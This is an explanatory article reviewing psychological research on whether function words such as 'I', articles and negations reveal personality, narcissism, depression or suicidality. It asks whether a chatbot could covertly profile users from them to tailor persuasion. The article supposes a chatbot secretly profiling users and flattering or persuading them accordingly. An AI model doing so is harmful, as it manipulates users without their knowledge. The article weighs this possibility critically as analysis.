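# Language models inferring psychological traits from function words to tailor persuasion

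## Background: function words, personality traits and the profiling question

Function words are grammatical words with little meaning of their own, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and negations. People differ slightly but measurably in how often they use these words, and psychologists have linked some of those differences to personality and to distress. A regular chatbot user types thousands of function words. In principle, a system could use them to build a psychological profile without the user's knowledge and adjust its replies to be more persuasive to that user.

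Here is a message that someone might type to a chatbot late in the evening, with the function words in bold:

> **I can't** sleep **and I don't** know **if the** job **is a** mistake, **but my** sister says **I should** stay.

Thirteen of the twenty words are function words. The other seven (sleep, know, job, mistake, sister, says, stay) are content words, meaning the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that convey the topic. A reader could roughly guess the topic from those seven, but the thirteen function words alone, "I can't and I don't if the is a but my I should", could come from a message about almost anything.

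Psychologists took an interest in function words because there are so few of them and people use them so much. In *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, Chung and Pennebaker (2007) report that a native English speaker knows well over 100,000 words, and that fewer than 400 of these are function words but make up more than half of daily speech. (Other counts reach about 500, depending on which words are counted.) Speakers spend a fraction of a second on each one and hardly remember it afterwards. To illustrate this, Chung and Pennebaker ask readers to estimate how many articles they saw on the previous page. Articles make up 6.6% of the words in that chapter, against 4.0% in normal speech, a large difference that few readers would notice.

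Function words are attractive as a measurement because they appear whatever the topic and people rarely monitor them. Someone who wants to seem calm can avoid the word "worried", but hardly anyone thinks to limit their use of "I". However, Chung and Pennebaker allow that people composing a letter or a speech may think briefly about these words, and a typed chat message probably falls somewhere between a letter and a conversation in this respect.

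Function words also carry social information. A writer who chooses "the job" over "a job" assumes that the reader already knows which job. Chung and Pennebaker repeatedly tried to make people feel more or less group-oriented by getting them to use "we" or "I", and failed. They concluded that the words reflect a state of mind rather than produce it.

### Counting words with LIWC

Much of the research uses a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, write that Pennebaker's group had collected hundreds of essays about painful experiences and asked human judges to rate them. The judges disagreed with each other, were slow, and tended to get depressed, so Pennebaker and Martha Francis wrote LIWC to count words instead.

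The method is simple. LIWC goes through a text word by word and looks each word up in a set of category lists. It adds one to the tally of every category that contains the word, and at the end it divides each tally by the total number of words. For the chat message above, three of the categories come out like this:

| Category | Matching words | Count | Share of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-talk (first-person singular pronouns) | I, I, my, I | 4 | 20% |
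| Articles | the, a | 2 | 10% |
| Negations | can't, don't | 2 | 10% |

The categories overlap: "can't" and "don't" are auxiliary verbs as well as negations, so they add to both tallies.

One message is nearly useless for estimating a person's I-talk rate, but a few months of chat history may be plenty. "I", "me" and "my" together average about 5.4% of the words in Chung and Pennebaker's archive of 67 million words. A twenty-word message reaches 20% with only four of these words, so that rate doesn't justify any conclusion about the writer. Suppose a person's long-run rate is 5.4% and treat each word as an independent draw. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate, is then √(0.054 × 0.946 / n) for a text of n words. This is about 5 percentage points for 20 words, 0.7 for 1,000 words and 0.2 for 10,000. The true errors are larger, since pronouns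 come in clusters. LIWC's *How It Works*, the program's own guide, recommends scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words.

Collecting more text does not correct for the kind of writing a person is doing. The same three pronouns make up about 1.7% of the published writing in the archive and 9.1% of the experimental essays about emotional events, and much of that fivefold difference must come from the kind of writing. A user who asks a chatbot for relationship advice will produce more I-talk than a user with an identical personality who asks for help with a spreadsheet. Any profile built on raw rates would therefore partly reflect what people use the chatbot for.

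LIWC also ignores context. It counts "mad" as an anger word even in "I'm mad about him", and Tausczik and Pennebaker describe such measures as "still quite crude". In chat, users also paste in emails and drafts by other people, and a word counter would attribute every "I" in them to the user.

### Traits, questionnaires and the size of a correlation

The personality traits in this research are mostly the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait here means a lasting tendency rather than a passing mood. *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, a current questionnaire available from Colby College, uses "open-mindedness" for openness and "negative emotionality" for neuroticism, and divides the five traits into fifteen narrower facets.

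Researchers usually measure a trait by self-report, using a person's own answers to a questionnaire. On the 30-item *Big Five Inventory-2-Short Form (BFI-2-S)*, people rate how far they agree that they are someone who "tends to be quiet" or "is compassionate, has a soft heart", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Six items measure each trait. Some are reverse-scored, so strong agreement with "tends to be quiet" lowers the extraversion score. Soto and John, who developed the full questionnaire, tested it against both self-reports and peer reports and found it reliable and valid.

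The questionnaire is still an imperfect measure. Chung and Pennebaker point out that what people say about themselves often reflects their theories of themselves, so when a text-based score disagrees with the questionnaire, the questionnaire may be wrong.

Researchers use the correlation coefficient, r, to report how well two such measures agree. They convert each score to its distance above or below average, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread), then multiply each person's two converted scores and average the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve), people who are one standard deviation above average on the text score will, on average, be r standard deviations above average on the trait.

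For profiling, a more natural question is how often the text score puts a person in the correct half of the population. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the piece needed to answer it, a result that goes back to the nineteenth century. For two jointly normal measures with correlation r, the chance that a person falls below the median on both is

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

By symmetry, the chance of falling above the median on both is the same. Adding the two gives the chance that the text score and the trait agree:

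P(correct half) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This probability is 50% at r = 0 and 100% at r = 1. The values in between are lower than most people would guess. The table below compares three of them with benchmarks from *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019). The last column applies the same normal model to someone whose text score is two standard deviations above average.

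| r | Something of similar size | Correct half, all people | Correct half, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | Antihistamines and relief from a runny nose (.11) | 53.2% | 58% |
| .29 | Larger than about three quarters of 708 pooled correlations in social and personality psychology | 59.4% | 73% |
| .44 | Height and weight in US adults | 64.5% | 84% |

Readers may see higher success rates elsewhere because a popular shortcut converts r to 50 + 100r/2 percent, which would turn .29 into 64.5%. Funder and Ozer note that the shortcut does not account for cutting a continuous scale in half, and that dividing by 3 instead of 2 gives a much closer estimate.

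A 53% hit rate barely matters for any one user, but Funder and Ozer argue against dismissing small effects because they can add up. In their best-known example, a baseball player's skill correlates at only about .056 with the result of a single at-bat, yet it determines the player's results over a season of 550 at-bats. A system that sorted a million users at r = .10 would place about 32,000 more of them correctly than coin flips would, but it would still get about 468,000 wrong.

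The baseball logic works less well for a single user followed over time. Every at-bat is a new chance for skill to show, whereas a longer chat history only measures the user's word rates more precisely. If a person with low neuroticism happens to say "I" a lot, ten thousand more words will only confirm that habit. The outlier column is more worrying, because a system that acted only on extreme scores would be right considerably more often, though about very few people.

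### Why a text predictor might pick up traces of the writer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In training, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training process then adjusts the network slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this across a huge collection of writing. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people.

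The next word depends partly on who is writing, although personality is not an explicit part of that procedure. Someone who has used "I" four times in twenty words is more likely than average to use it again, and a hesitant writer is more likely to follow a claim with "but". Any pattern in the text so far that narrows down the kind of person writing will improve the prediction, so training tends to reward a model for detecting it.

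*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence. The researchers trained a separate model on each author's works and measured how well each model predicted a text it had not seen. The model with the lowest prediction error was always the one trained on the right author. Models trained only on function words or only on content words still captured patterns specific to an author. Models trained only on the sequence of parts of speech (noun, verb, article and so on) mostly failed to tell authors apart, which suggests that the choice of function words matters more than the grammatical structure.

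So next-word prediction can find the signal, but that is far from showing that a chatbot can infer neuroticism from a user's pronouns. Recognising an author means matching a set of habits to one known person, while trait inference (estimating a lasting psychological characteristic from text) needs habits that many people with the same trait share. A writer's traits can therefore be hard to infer even when the writer is easy to recognise.

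### From cue to persuasion

Five things must happen in sequence for function words to make a chatbot more persuasive. First, there must be a cue, meaning a pattern of words that varies with a trait. Second, the system must infer the trait from that cue. Third, it must keep the result as a profile, either in its internal activations during the conversation or in stored memory. Fourth, it must adapt its reply to the profile. Fifth, the adapted reply must persuade more than a good untailored reply would have.

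Losses at each step multiply, so one weak step limits the whole effect. Suppose that a message written for introverts gains as much with introverts as it loses with extraverts. A system that classifies people correctly with probability p then gets only 2p − 1 of the benefit of perfect knowledge. At r = .29 that is about 19%, and at r = .10 about 6%. If the system adapts in only half of its conversations, the figures drop to 9% and 3%. The assumptions are invented for illustration, but they show why an impressive result at one step is weak evidence about the final effect.

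Much of the public concern about psychological targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In 2019 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found that the firm had used deception to harvest personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users for voter profiling. According to the FTC's complaint, an algorithm used data including quiz answers and "likes" of public pages to generate personality scores for app users and their Facebook friends.

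That account did not involve function words. The scheme started at the second link in the chain, using a different kind of cue, and a chatbot could do the same. A user who types "I've always been an anxious person" reveals the trait in content words, so the chatbot does not need to count pronouns to infer it. Evidence that chatbots can profile people, or that tailored messages persuade them, therefore does not by itself show that function words play a role.

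## What function words reveal about personality

People with a given trait do use some function words more than other people do, but the differences are much smaller than popular accounts suggest. The rate at which someone uses "the" or "I" changes the probability that they have a trait by a few percentage points. UT Austin News' *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership* (2011), an article about Pennebaker's research, compares people's words to fingerprints that can reveal their honesty or their status in a group. That comparison overstates the evidence, because a fingerprint identifies one person almost without error.

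### Early studies

Researchers collect text from people who have filled in a personality questionnaire, run it through LIWC, and correlate every word category with every trait. This basic method has changed little since Pennebaker and King applied it to students' writing in 1999.

Yarkoni applied this method to blogs in 2010. The bloggers wrote about whatever they liked and did not know at the time that anyone would compare their words with their personality. The 694 blogs averaged 115,423 words each, written over about two years. With that much text, the word rates are fairly steady. When Yarkoni randomly split each blog's posts into two halves, a category's rate in one half correlated with its rate in the other at .81 on average.

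Yarkoni calculated 330 correlations (66 word categories times five traits), and 145 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about 16, so word use does correlate with personality. However, only 15 of the 30 correlations that Pennebaker and King had reported appeared again among the bloggers.

Function words correlated most strongly with openness. Bloggers who scored high on it used more articles (r = .20) and prepositions (.17) and fewer pronouns (−.21). Those high on neuroticism used more first-person singular pronouns (.12) and negations (.11). Agreeable bloggers used "we" more (.18), and conscientious ones used fewer negations (−.17).

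The openness result also casts some doubt on whether function words are independent of topic. Open bloggers wrote less about home (−.20) and family (−.17). A post about a film or an election probably needs more nouns than a post about the weekend, and nouns come with articles and prepositions. Some of the "style" of open people may just come from their subject matter.

### What the pooled evidence shows

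A study that calculates 330 correlations will produce some strong ones by chance, so pooled results are a better guide. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples totaling 85,724 people and examined 52 LIWC categories in English text. The strongest correlation between each self-reported trait and any category ranged from .08 for extraversion to .14 for agreeableness.

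All the categories together explained an average of 5.1% of the variance in self-reported traits. This is the share of the differences between people that the best weighted combination of categories accounts for. It equals the square of that combination's correlation with the trait, so 5.1% corresponds to a correlation of about .23. Under the normal model from the previous section, a correlation of that size would correctly place 57% of people in the upper or lower half of the population on a trait.

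Even these figures are slightly higher than the observed correlations, because they are corrected for the questionnaires' unreliability. The correction divides the observed correlation by √α, where α is the questionnaire's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. For I-talk and neuroticism, an observed correlation of .09 and a typical α of .83 give .09/√.83, or about .10. The corrected value estimates the word rate's correlation with the trait itself, rather than with an imperfect questionnaire score.

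To find out what function words contribute, one has to go to Koutsoumpis and colleagues' supplementary tables, which list every category for every trait. The table below shows the main function-word categories next to the strongest emotion or social category. (The originals use emotional stability, so the signs in the neuroticism row are reversed here.)

| Trait (self-report) | I-talk | "We" | Articles | Prepositions | Negations | Strongest emotion or social category |
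|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.07 | .00 | .09 | .02 | −.04 | Family, −.08 |
| Conscientiousness | −.03 | .04 | .02 | .05 | −.06 | Negative emotion, −.12 |
| Extraversion | .01 | .06 | −.04 | −.02 | −.05 | Social words, .08 |
| Agreeableness | −.01 | .07 | −.03 | .02 | −.06 | Anger, −.14 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | −.05 | −.05 | −.03 | .08 | Negative emotion, .12 |

The largest function-word correlation in the table is .10, between neuroticism and the use of first-person singular pronouns (I-talk). Openness is the only trait that correlates more strongly with a function-word category than with emotion and social words, and the difference is slight. The correlation between openness and article use was .20 among Yarkoni's bloggers but is only .09 in the pooled data.

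Koutsoumpis and colleagues calculated how much variance in personality each type of word explains on its own. Nine function-word categories together explained 1.3% on average, ranging from 0.9% for conscientiousness to 1.7% for neuroticism. Content words explained 3.7%. A figure of 1.3% corresponds to a combined correlation of about .11, which would correctly place roughly 54% of people above or below the median on a trait. The comparison somewhat favors content words because they had 37 categories, and function words explained slightly more variance per category. But someone profiling a user can use all the categories, and most of the information LIWC extracts is in the content words.

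These numbers show the limits of what LIWC can do with function words. It counts "the" and "a" as one category and ignores word order, so "she drinks, but I love her" and "I love her, but she drinks" get the same counts. A more flexible method that reads whole sentences could in principle find patterns that these counts miss, so it might do better.

Another weakness is that a single cue can suggest several traits at once. Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran their own manuscript through LIWC for fun and found that 6.46% of its words were articles. According to their results, this suggests high openness, high emotional stability and low extraversion. It could also reflect the genre, since academic prose is full of articles whoever writes it.

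### Self-reports and other people's ratings

Word use correlates far more strongly with personality when someone else rates the writer. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that the strongest correlations with observers' ratings ranged from .18 to .39, and that the LIWC categories explained 38.5% of the variance in those ratings on average, compared with 5.1% for self-reports.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps explain the gap. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's two halves, cue validity (the correlation between a cue and the person's own trait score) and cue utilization (the correlation between the cue and an observer's judgement). An observer who has little information about someone besides their words will base the judgement on those words, so the words and the judgement will correlate strongly even if the judgement is wrong.

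Swearing correlates with agreeableness at −.10 when people rate themselves and −.39 when observers rate them. For I-talk and neuroticism, the correlations are .10 and .29. Observers are right about the direction in both cases, but they treat the cue as three or four times more informative than the self-ratings justify.

To some extent, the observers could be right and the self-reports wrong. A hostile person may not admit to being hostile, and the previous section gave other reasons to distrust questionnaires. But the observers' ratings agreed poorly with self-reports in the two samples where Koutsoumpis and colleagues could compare them. The correlations ranged from .21 to .41 in a sample of 96 people with six raters each, and from .03 to .13 in a sample of 942 people with one rater each. The simplest reading is that language affects how others judge people more than it reflects how people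 see themselves.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The observer results come from five samples with 1,637 people, and the 95% confidence interval for swearing and agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07. Fitting 51 categories to so little data also tends to inflate the variance explained. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to account for all of it.

Function words also played a small part in observers' judgements, explaining about 5% of the variance in their ratings, compared with 29% for content words. The main exception was neuroticism, where function words explained 12%.

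Koutsoumpis and colleagues examined 260 pairs of word category and personality trait. In 20 of them, the word category correlated in the same direction with self-ratings and observer ratings of the trait, which they call a "kernel of truth". Only four of the 20 involve function words (first-person singular pronouns, total pronouns, negations and articles), and all four relate to neuroticism. If function words are useful for profiling at all, they are probably most useful for neuroticism.

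"Accuracy" can mean matching human raters' impressions of users or matching users' descriptions of themselves, and the difference matters when inferred traits are used to tailor persuasion. A system that learned to imitate human impressions could match raters closely and still predict users' self-descriptions very poorly.

### Why other studies report higher correlations

Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, were more optimistic. They pooled 23 estimates of how well computer text analysis predicts self-reported traits and found average correlations from .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to .30 for openness. They point out that different questionnaires for the same trait often correlate with each other at less than .50, so .30 looks fairly respectable.

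These 23 estimates differ from the results of Koutsoumpis and colleagues partly because many of them come from systems that combine hundreds of cues into one score, whereas a single LIWC category is one cue. Moreno and colleagues classed four of the estimates as coming from trained prediction models. Those four averaged .42 to .58, depending on the trait, and the rest averaged .21 to .25.

But some of the estimates are not combined scores. For Yarkoni's blogs, Moreno and colleagues list correlations of .22, .19, .17, .21 and .17 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For four of the five traits, the figure is the largest of the 66 category correlations that Yarkoni reported. The largest of 66 correlations tends to overstate the true relationship, because luck helps determine which one is largest.

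The estimates also vary widely. For openness, they range from .02 in a sample of 3,731 people to .78 in a sample of 376. Estimates averaged .37 to .50 in conference papers but only .22 to .25 in journal papers. With such a spread, the average does little to predict how well any particular system would perform, and I-talk or article counts alone would certainly not reach .30.

Moreno and colleagues roughly compare style with content. For extraversion, studies using only "syntactic" information averaged .15, those using only "semantic" information averaged .30, and those using both averaged .40. For agreeableness, the three figures were .20, .22 and .38. This suggests that style adds some information beyond content. However, their syntactic group covers much more than function words, including punctuation, spelling, word length and even short sequences of words, which can reveal a lot about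 the topic.

### Does "I" reveal a narcissist?

The best-known popular claim about function words is that narcissists say "I" a lot, and some early evidence supported it. For *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns* (1988), researchers recorded 24 men and 24 women talking for about five minutes on any topic, then gave them a narcissism questionnaire. Those with higher scores tended to use more first-person singular pronouns.

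Forty-eight people are too few to settle the matter. Even if the true correlation were zero, about one in 20 samples of that size would show a correlation beyond ±.28.

*Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) reports a test a hundred times larger. Five laboratories gathered data from 4,811 people in English and German, using five measures of narcissism and tasks that ranged from private to public and from personal to impersonal. The overall correlation between narcissism and the use of first-person singular pronouns was .02 (95% confidence interval −.02 to .04). It was also near zero within each kind of task, and for "I" and "me" separately.

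The lack of a relationship between narcissism and I-talk, the use of first-person singular pronouns, is an unusually clear negative result for psychology. *Could this really be the end?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, asked whether the result would stop people from diagnosing narcissism by counting pronouns, and answered "Probably not". Carey and colleagues were puzzled that people so strongly perceive I-talk as a sign of narcissism. The gap between self-reports and observers' ratings is more extreme here because observers rely on a cue with no validity.

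The negative result concerns grandiose narcissism, the boastful kind. *Notes from the Underground* (Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues, 2024) examined vulnerable narcissism, a more insecure and defensive form, in five new studies with between 211 and 1,253 people each. Vulnerable narcissism did correlate with I-talk, at .12, but neuroticism correlated with I-talk at .15, and the overlap between the two traits accounted for vulnerable narcissism's link. Rumination (dwelling on the same thoughts repeatedly) correlated with I-talk at .14 and partly explained the link between neuroticism and I-talk.

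A chatbot that took frequent use of "I" as a sign of vanity and flattered those users would be making a mistake, perhaps an especially bad one, because people who say "I" often are slightly more anxious on average. The next section covers the link with depression, which is similar in size.

### Does "I" reveal low status?

The claim about status has better support, though it concerns a person's position in a conversation rather than a lasting trait. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) reports five studies of people interacting in small groups or pairs. Higher-ranking people focused more on others and less on themselves. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, they used "I", "me" and "my" less and words such as "you" and "we" more. This held in person and in writing, whether the differences in rank were real or created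 by the researchers.

If assigning someone a rank changes their pronouns, the pronouns reflect the situation. The same lecturer may write "I was wondering if I could" in an email to the dean and "you should" in an email to a student an hour later. A system that saw only one of those emails would get the lecturer's general status wrong half the time.

Körner and colleagues tested how powerful people feel in general, which is closer to a trait. In each of two studies, 200 German-speaking participants wrote about themselves in around 50 words. I-talk correlated with their sense of power at .08 in the first study and .06 in the second. Both correlations are compatible with zero, and both are positive, while the popular claim predicts a negative one. In the second study, where participants described their jobs, I-talk correlated with felt power at work at −.02.

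This is a weak test, because almost everyone says "I" when asked to describe themselves, and 50 words is very short. The result doesn't contradict Kacewicz and colleagues, since feeling powerful differs from outranking the person you are talking to. But it doesn't support the idea that a chatbot could read a user's general standing from pronouns. Strangers who read the texts rated people who used more I-talk as less dominant (−.19 and −.14), although the writers' own dominance scores were barely related to I-talk (.04 and −.08).

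### What changes the correlations

Correlations between function words and personality traits depend on the setting, which is a problem for a profile built from averages over many studies. In their supplementary tables, Koutsoumpis and colleagues report that "we" correlates with agreeableness at .03 in informal language, such as social media posts, and at .11 in more careful language. "We" correlates with conscientiousness at .15 in speech but only .03 in writing. Prepositions correlate with conscientiousness at .06 when people write without expecting an immediate answer and at −.02 in live exchanges, although only four samples were live. A typed conversation with a chatbot is informal, written and nearly live, a combination that doesn't match most of the data.

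Longer texts mostly gave stronger correlations in this meta-analysis, as expected, since random error in short texts pulls correlations towards zero. Koutsoumpis and colleagues corrected for error in the questionnaires but not in the word counts, so their average correlations may understate those a long chat history would give. But the increase would probably be modest. Yarkoni had over 100,000 words per person and still found a correlation of only .12 between I-talk and neuroticism, and Moreno and colleagues found no significant effect of text length.

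A system that appears to detect personality from "I" could be partly detecting age and gender. *The story of “I” tracking* (2021), a review of research on I-talk, links frequent use of "I" to being younger, being female and having lower status. Age and gender do not seem to account for the basic findings, since over 90% of Yarkoni's significant correlations held after controlling for both. But the strength of a cue can also vary between groups. In the pooled data, the correlation between "we" and extraversion rose by about .04 for every ten-year increase in the sample's average age.

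Language is the least explored of these factors. Koutsoumpis and colleagues analysed only English, and Carey and colleagues added German. In both languages a sentence normally needs a stated subject, so people say "I" whether or not they mean to draw attention to themselves. Speakers of Chinese, Spanish or Japanese can often leave the pronoun out, so using it is more of a choice. That might make "I" more revealing in those languages, or it might only mark emphasis.

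The closest thing to evidence is Moreno and colleagues' four estimates from Chinese text. Prediction was no worse than in English, and it was significantly better for conscientiousness (.48 against .23). Personality can therefore be predicted from text in a language that drops pronouns, but this doesn't show that pronouns contributed, because the systems could use any word in the text.

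## What function words reveal about distress and vulnerability

In large pooled studies, depressed people say "I" slightly more often than other people. The correlation is about as small as those between function words and personality, and it seems to reflect a general proneness to distress more than depression in particular. Frequent use of "I" is also poor evidence of how easily someone can be persuaded.

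### Depression and I-talk

Psychologists usually explain the link between depression and first-person singular pronouns through self-focused attention. *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) describes a theory by Pyszczynski and Greenberg in which someone loses an important source of self-esteem, such as a partner or a parent, and turns inward to deal with the loss. A person who can't stop focusing inward sets standards they can't reach and feels worse. Their preoccupation with themselves should then lead them to use words like "I", "me" and "my" more often.

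Edwards and Holtzman (2017) pooled 21 studies covering 3,758 people in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* and found a correlation of .13 (95% confidence interval .10 to .16). They included many unpublished results, because researchers who find no correlation often don't publish. The correlation did not differ significantly by publication status or gender.

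*Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (Tackman et al., 2019) pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the US and Germany. The researchers preregistered the analysis, committing to a plan in advance. They found a correlation of .10 (.07 to .13) between depression and self-referential language, close to the earlier estimate.

Tølbøll's own meta-analysis covered fewer people and found larger effects. In ten studies comparing depressed and healthy people, the depressed group's average rate of I-talk was 0.44 standard deviations higher. If the rates follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen depressed person will say "I" more than a randomly chosen healthy person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. In studies that measured the severity of depression, it correlated with I-talk at .19 (.10 to .27).

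The kind of text may explain some of the gap. Nearly all of Tølbøll's participants were talking or writing about themselves, for example in therapy interviews, journals about a serious loss, or essays on their deepest thoughts about sex. Tølbøll found that the type of task made no difference, but that test compared written tasks with spoken ones. Tackman and colleagues found a difference between personal and impersonal topics, which Tølbøll's test did not compare.

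The small group of pronouns that make up I-talk may be about as informative about distress as emotion words. In Tølbøll's data, depressed and healthy people differed by 0.72 standard deviations in their use of negative emotion words, a larger difference than for I-talk. But those studies showed signs of publication bias, and negative emotion words correlated with severity at only .12.

### Distress more than depression

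Tackman and colleagues also asked whether I-talk is a sign of depression itself or of negative emotionality, the tendency to become upset easily. Negative emotionality is essentially neuroticism, which the previous section linked to I-talk. Depressed people tend to score high on it, so if I-talk correlates with either depression or negative emotionality, it will correlate somewhat with the other.

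To separate them, researchers calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how I-talk and depression would correlate among people with the same level of negative emotionality. If I stands for I-talk, D for depression and N for negative emotionality, the formula is

r(ID, holding N fixed) = (r_ID − r_IN × r_DN) / √((1 − r_IN²)(1 − r_DN²)).

Holtzman and colleagues found that I-talk correlates at .10 with depression and .15 with neuroticism. Suppose that depression and neuroticism correlate at .60, a figure chosen for illustration. Controlling for neuroticism would then reduce the correlation between I-talk and depression from .10 to about .01. Controlling for depression would reduce the correlation between I-talk and neuroticism only from .15 to about .11.

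Tackman and colleagues found that controlling for negative emotionality substantially reduced the link between I-talk and depression, but controlling for depression did not substantially reduce the link between I-talk and negative emotionality. They concluded that I-talk is better understood as a marker of proneness to distress. Tackman says in a University of Arizona article that I-talk "may not be very good at assessing depression in particular" (Blue, 2018, *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*).

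A later study found partly different results. Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023), in *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, transcribed interviews with 486 people in Philadelphia about their recent problems. Clinical interviewers rated each person's depression and anxiety separately, which most earlier studies had not done. I-talk correlated at .23 with what the two conditions had in common. It also remained linked to depression after the researchers controlled for anxiety, but not to anxiety after they controlled for depression.

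These results can both be right. Stade and colleagues controlled for anxiety, which is only one part of the negative emotionality that Tackman and colleagues controlled for, so they removed less of the general distress. Their depression-specific link was also fragile, losing significance when they used yes-or-no diagnoses instead of severity ratings. I-talk probably reflects distress in general, and depression somewhat more than other forms of it.

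The .23 correlation is not an estimate for ordinary users. Nearly half of the participants were in a major depressive episode, and a sample with so many severe cases gives a higher correlation than the general public would. The participants were also answering a clinician's questions about what was bothering them, so the conversations were unusually personal.

### Where the link disappears

Tackman and colleagues found no link between depression and I-talk in impersonal contexts. In Blue's article, Tackman says the link with negative emotionality appears when people talk about a recent breakup but not when they describe a picture. This seriously limits the profiling of chatbot users, because many of their requests are more like describing a picture than talking about a breakup. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula or a summary of a report may use "I" a few times, but nothing in this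 evidence suggests that those uses reveal distress.

The link was also absent for "my". Tackman and Mehl suggest that "my" connects the speaker to another person or thing, which takes attention off the self. Phrases like "my code" and "my essay" are probably very common in chat, and LIWC's usual category counts "my" together with "I" and "me".

Even within personal topics, the link between "I" and depression depends on what the person is describing. According to *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder*, depressed people used "I" more when describing negative memories, while healthy people used it more when describing positive ones. The two groups did not differ on neutral memories. A system that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression might therefore misclassify a user who is telling a happy holiday story.

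The most direct test of whether these markers carry over between kinds of text is *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues, 2025). It collected eight types of text from 218 Australian adults over nine weeks. Among other tasks, participants copied in text messages they had sent to close friends, wrote imaginary social media posts, kept emotion diaries and described a picture. The researchers randomised the order of the repeated tasks and compared 113 LIWC categories with symptom questionnaires.

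No word category correlated consistently with depression or anxiety across the tasks. I-talk, the use of first-person singular pronouns, did not correlate significantly with depression in any single task or in the combined text. With every category available, the best models based on the combined text explained only 8% of the variance in depression and 3% in anxiety.

However, this trial is weak evidence against a correlation as small as .10. O'Dea and colleagues chose their sample size to detect correlations of .3 to .5. With 218 people, a true correlation of .10 would reach significance only about 31% of the time, and less often after correcting for the many categories tested. Everyone in the trial also had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, so it could not compare distressed people with healthy ones. The trial does show that no marker was strong enough to be useful in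 all kinds of text, including the private messages that most resemble chat.

I-talk also seems to fail in some languages where speakers can leave out "I". The previous section left open whether the pronoun would be more revealing in such languages, and for depression the answer so far looks like no:

- In Turkish, *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* reports no relationship between first-person singular words and depression scores. Turkish verb endings already show who is speaking, so a separate word for "I" often marks emphasis or contrast.
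- In Korean, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* also reports no significant relationship, although all the patients already had a bipolar diagnosis, which may have hidden one.
- In Chinese, *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person singular pronouns did not play an important part in its detection model. Depressed users often dropped the subject, and Chinese speakers also use "I" to express closeness to the person they are addressing.

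### Anxiety, suicidal thoughts and absolutist words

The largest set of real chat data in this research comes from krisenchat, a German counselling service that young people contact by text message. Efe, Baldofski and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, analysed 661,131 messages from 6,962 users. The table shows how some word categories correlated with the problems counsellors noted.

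| Category | Type of word | Depression | Anxiety | Suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "me", "my") | Function | .08 | −.01 | .11 |
| First-person plural ("we", "us", "our") | Function | −.14 | −.04 | −.10 |
| Negations ("no", "not", "never") | Function | −.06 | −.06 | .18 |
| Negative emotion ("hurt", "worried", "sad") | Content | .12 | .15 | .04 |
| Positive emotion ("love", "nice", "sweet") | Content | .01 | .00 | −.05 |

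The function words are nearly useless as markers of anxiety, and negative emotion words work best. The strongest marker of depression is less use of "we", which may reflect isolation. O'Dea and colleagues also found that depressed participants used "we" less in their combined text (−.25). "We" may therefore deserve more attention than "I", which gets most of it now.

Suicidality is the only column where all three function-word categories have stronger correlations than either emotion category. The negations probably come from what suicidal people need to express. "I can't do this any more" consists almost entirely of function words, but any reader would understand it, and a system that reads whole sentences could notice it without counting words. Efe and colleagues tested only seven categories and did not include words about death.

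The correlations also call for caution because the counsellors identified the problems from the same chats that LIWC analysed. They therefore partly reflect how words affect a reader and, as the previous section showed, readers' judgements correlate with word use far more strongly than people's reports about themselves do.

Context had a much larger effect on I-talk than any symptom did. First-person singular pronouns made up 11.6% of the average krisenchat user's words, about twice the average in Chung and Pennebaker's archive. Some of the difference may come from comparing German with English, but much of it must come from the personal subject matter.

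Whether negations suggest more or less distress also depends on the situation. They correlate positively with neuroticism in the pooled personality data, but Stade and colleagues found that more anxious people used fewer of them. The researchers attribute this to the interviewer asking about a list of possible problems. Someone with no trouble at work or in the family answers "no" and "not really", while an anxious person describes the trouble.

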